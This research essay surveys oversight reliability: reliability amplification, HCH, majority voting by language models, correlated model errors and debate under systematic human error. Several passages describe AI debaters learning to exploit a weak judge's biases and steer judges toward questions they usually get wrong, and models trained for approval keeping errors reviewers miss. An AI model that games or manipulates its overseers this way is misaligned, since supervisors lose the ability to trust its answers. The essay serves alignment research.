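In 2016, Christiano described the problem of accumulating failures. Suppose an answer draws on ten copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance of failing, and any failure spoils the answer. The answer then fails almost 10% of the time. An answer that draws on ten of those answers fails 63% of the time, and at the next level failure is almost certain. A scheme that makes an agent more capable by delegation can therefore also make it much less reliable.

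Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, would turn an agent that fails with a small probability ε into one of similar ability that fails with a much smaller probability. In his proposal, three copies of the agent discuss what to do, and each suggests an action. Each copy then votes for all the suggestions it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes.

If each copy fails 1% of the time (ε = 1%), two or more of the three fail together about 0.03% of the time. A single failure is much more common, at about 3%. If the procedure then chose at random, it would pick the bad suggestion a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be 1% again. To improve on that, the two sound copies have to recognise good suggestions more often than chance. If they always do, the failure rate drops to about 0.03%, and an answer that draws on ten of these trios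 fails about 0.3% of the time, less often than a single copy.

Computers already use a simpler version, in which they repeat a calculation three times and keep the majority result. Christiano explains why this is harder with open-ended questions:

- **There may be no single right answer.** If 99 answers are good, one is bad and each copy picks at random, the copies will rarely match. Unless they can come to agree on a good answer, the failure rate stays at 1%.
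- **Decisions may depend on one another.** The copy whose first move wins may be the only one that knows what the second should be. If that copy then fails, the others can't take over unless they have agreed on a shared plan.
- **One copy may be cleverer than the rest.** A bad copy with more ability could persuade the other two.
- **Discussion takes time.** Each copy has less of it left for the question itself.

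The approach also assumes that the chance of failure is small on every question. That is reasonable for a worker who occasionally loses concentration, but not for Mara once she regards all blunt messages as civil. If independent judges are each wrong 60% of the time on some question, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Christiano treats questions on which an agent usually fails as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. A long run of judgments could produce both problems, since tiredness causes occasional lapses and a shifted standard causes repeated mistakes on the same kind of item.

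### HCH compared with crowdwork

William Saunders, another alignment researcher, argues that imagining HCH as a crowd of hired workers only partly explains why it might be safe. He compares three versions.

In the first, Bob works on Mechanical Turk. He gets a question in ordinary language, thinks briefly, and either answers it or writes subquestions for other workers. The case for safety depends on Bob having good intentions, reasoning like a human, and writing things other people can read.

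In the second, a safety team led by Alice writes a table of 100 million possible questions, each with the subquestions to ask and simple code for combining the replies. The "human" in HCH is then just a search through this table.

In the third, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split up questions, and Bob studies it and applies its rules. The team tests how people use the manual and monitors Bob's work, so safety depends mainly on the team's preparation.

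Findings about crowdwork apply most directly to the first version, where Bob has the same reasons as any paid worker to save effort. Each subquestion he asks means another reply to read, so he may learn to ask fewer, much as survey respondents learn to say no to filter questions. The stable accuracy of Visual Genome's workers is only mildly reassuring, because deciding how to split a question is much more open-ended than their work, and gold questions can't easily detect that Bob failed to ask a useful subquestion.

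The lookup table moves the risk of fatigue from running the system to writing the table, which would take more than 800 working years at one minute an entry. If a tired author makes a mistake, every branch of the tree that looks up that entry repeats it, but the team only has to correct it once. With the manual, Bob's standards can still drift, but his supervisors can compare his work with written rules, which also make good gold questions easier to write.

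One objection is that the table and the manual give up much of the approach's appeal. People had hoped that a system that learned to reason as humans do would cope with unforeseen problems, but these two versions again rely on researchers to foresee the important ones. Saunders partly accepts this. He replies that somebody with a manual can still understand a question with a typo in it, which a table could not handle, and that the team could add many entries, including checks for answers that make no sense.

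Ideal HCH avoids most of the problems of crowdwork. Hugh's copies don't worry about rejected work, leave when they get bored, or compare one item with the last. But they also never get better with practice, unlike the experts who annotated persuasion techniques, who seem to have improved. Because the copies are all Hugh, they share every blind spot and lack the different backgrounds that five crowdworkers would bring to a question. A vote among them can therefore only remove mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next.

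### Language models as the judges

A language model can answer small questions all day without getting bored. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a very long task into single steps and had a model vote on each. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

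Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, covered one move. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p*, all its wrong answers are the same, and the required lead is *k*, then *s* moves are all correct with probability

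$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The model made roughly one mistake in 1,000 when its responses were short. At that rate, a run without voting would typically go wrong within a few thousand moves. The formula gives a 99.9% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly with a lead of three votes, and the real run did so.

Error rates per move stayed about the same when the puzzle had more disks, because each call dealt with one move and included no other history. A model that solves the whole puzzle in one conversation has to keep track of more and more text, and its answers become less reliable. So language models also get worse over a long run, and starting each call afresh prevents this.

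The formula also assumes that votes on the same move are independent. When Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 moves twice, the model got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict. Some moves seemed to lead the model into long, tangled responses, and its accuracy fell to about 90% once a response passed about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words). The system therefore discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced double errors, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

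A single bad step could have ruined the run. If the model had given a particular wrong answer 60% of the time on one of the million moves, and the right answer the other 40%, voting would have picked the right answer with probability 1 / (1 + 1.5³), or 23%. The whole run could then have succeeded at most 23% of the time.

The puzzle is also much easier to divide than most problems. Each move has a definite right answer, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a plan and coming up with one, and they tested only the first. Ought's judges had to decide whether a few quotes supported a claim, where the right answer is less clear than it is for a move in the puzzle.

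### Do different models make different mistakes?

Meyerson and colleagues suggest using more varied prompts and models to make errors less alike, but varying the models may help less than hoped. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which could mislead people too.

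*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how correlated errors can weaken a majority vote. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote did worse than the best model partly because it gave every model equal weight, but the errors were also correlated. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

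*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains why adding voters stops helping, using the same correction for correlation that applies to the tweet labels. *N* voters with an average correlation of ρ count as only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent voters, and if the correlation is positive, that number never exceeds 1/ρ. However many voters there are, most of them will still get some of the same questions wrong.

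Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten AI judges. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never provide as much as five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons between AI systems that the researchers examined, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors.

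The average correlation alone doesn't determine how badly a vote will do because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, errors that most judges share have a different effect from errors concentrated in a small group. If two of five judges always make the same mistakes, they can't outvote the other three, but they reduce the number of further mistakes the group can tolerate.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much error would remain with unlimited voters, using the example of a model that is right 80% of the time. For most of the correlations measured between openly available models from different families, an infinitely large majority vote would keep between 21% and 90% of the single model's errors, so the error rate would fall from 20% to between 4% and 18%.

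Human judges may have an advantage over models because their errors are less correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three leading models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The human figures come from different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. People who work under the same conditions can also share errors, as the translation raters did when they all saw the same preceding item. Still, replacing five tired people with five calls to one model may make errors harder to remove by voting.

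### What a model keeps from its labelers

Replacing people with a model removes boredom, the wish to finish quickly and the influence of the previous item, as long as each call starts afresh. It also makes testing easier, because a supervisor can give a model the same question a thousand times without earlier answers affecting later ones, which is impossible with a human labeler.

The model retains whatever it learned from its training examples. Suppose Mara labels curt replies rude 80% of the time in the first half of her run and 10% of the time in the second, or 45% overall. A model that picks the most common label, and can't distinguish early labels from late ones, will label every curt reply civil for as long as it is used, although Mara usually did so only in the second half of her run.

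Scattered mistakes do much less damage. In experiments with handwritten digits, a model could learn well from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label was slightly more common than any single wrong one. If those twenty labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two, and the correct label gives the right digit a third. Like voting, training averages out errors that point in different directions but keeps errors that point the same way.

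In iterated amplification, a mistake that survives training can spread, because the person H builds new answers out of the model X's replies. If X has learned to accept a certain kind of weak evidence, H receives conclusions that rest on it and may not see the evidence itself. Christiano and colleagues train X without an outside measure of success, so nothing else in the loop would reveal the problem. H could correct the mistake in later rounds only if H no longer had the habit that caused it.

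Declining judgment is more dangerous when a model trains on people's approval than when it imitates them. Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0. If reviewers accidentally approve 1% of bad answers, those answers earn 0.01 on average, and training still discourages them. But if tired reviewers always miss the flaw in one kind of bad answer, that kind earns the full reward and training doesn't discourage it.

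*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that do alignment research. Some research tasks, such as judging how far an experiment's result applies elsewhere, have no clear standard, and people judge them badly in consistent ways. A model trained on those judgments will repeat the flaws. Training for approval also leaves mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues add that separate findings from models with the same training may share an error, so a large body of evidence can look stronger than it is. They argue that this can happen but don't measure how often it does. Their argument doesn't depend on fatigue, since rested experts can have the same flaws, but a shift in standards over a long run would add to them.

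### Testing the people who do the checking

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that researchers shouldn't wait for better AI to find out whether people are good enough judges. The paper focuses on debate, a method related to iterated amplification. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which system was more truthful and useful. People can play all three roles, so researchers can test the human side without any machine learning.

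Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge would reach correct answers that they couldn't have found alone, while debaters would learn to exploit a weak judge's biases. There may be a threshold of ability between these outcomes, though Irving and Askell call this only an intuition. If they are right, a small decline could matter a great deal for judges who start just above the threshold and hardly at all for the rest. Voting has a similar threshold, since it makes slightly good judgments much better and slightly bad ones worse.

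One of their informal trials shows how a mistake can arise without anyone being tired. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, one of whom argued for the false answer. The lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the dishonest expert. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. A panel with the same misunderstanding would have voted the same way. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem.

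Irving and Askell recommend tasks where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't. Researchers could use the same tasks to measure decline by giving each debate to some judges early in a long session and to others late. Their comparison of judging with forecasting offers some hope, because the best amateur forecasters in one large project stayed accurate for years. Unlike forecasters, though, judges of hard questions often don't find out whether they were right.

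### Assuming that some answers are wrong

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the debaters repeatedly narrow their disagreement to a smaller question, and people judge only the last one. This saves a great deal of human effort, but it also means that the result of a long debate can depend on a single human judgment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, identified systematic human error as a weak point of this plan. Its researchers discuss a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from 2025. (Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI on tasks that they couldn't judge unaided.)

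Random errors are easier to handle because a scheme can repeat the question and average the answers. If people are consistently wrong about a question, the scheme has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Nobody knows which answers are wrong, so the Institute's researchers assume only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and they change the rules of debate to allow for it. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it's false. Bob may overwrite the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. With ideal debaters, Alice then wins only if she has an argument that holds whichever answers Bob overwrites.

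An argument that needs all 20 of its steps has no such protection, because Bob can win by overwriting one answer. Alice would need several separate routes to the same conclusion. One reader objected that even this may not be enough, because only a tiny fraction of all possible answers bear on any particular question, and Bob might be able to overwrite all of those. The protection would then be so strict that Alice could hardly ever win, even when she was right.

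A second objection is that it is unclear how to measure ε without correct answers to compare against. One reply is that more time and expertise sometimes produce a more accurate answer, which can serve as the standard. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The researcher who proposed this admitted that it sets ε based on competitiveness rather than safety.

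The Institute's researchers themselves raise a third difficulty: ε depends on which questions judges get. Suppose judges are wrong on 2% of the questions they normally meet. If trained debaters steer the discussion until half of the questions that reach a judge belong to that 2%, the judge will be wrong half the time. Long runs make this worse because a value of ε measured with rested judges may be too low for the same judges hours later. The mix of questions also changes as the debaters improve, which can itself shift judges' standards.

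*Can we trust the judge* proposes studying judges with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates two reasons for a wrong answer. A judge may be unable to tell good arguments from bad ones, or may tell them apart well but set the threshold for accepting them too high or too low. Repeating the measurement over a working day would show which of these changes. A judge whose threshold has shifted may only need feedback on a few cases with known answers, but one who can no longer tell the arguments apart needs to stop.
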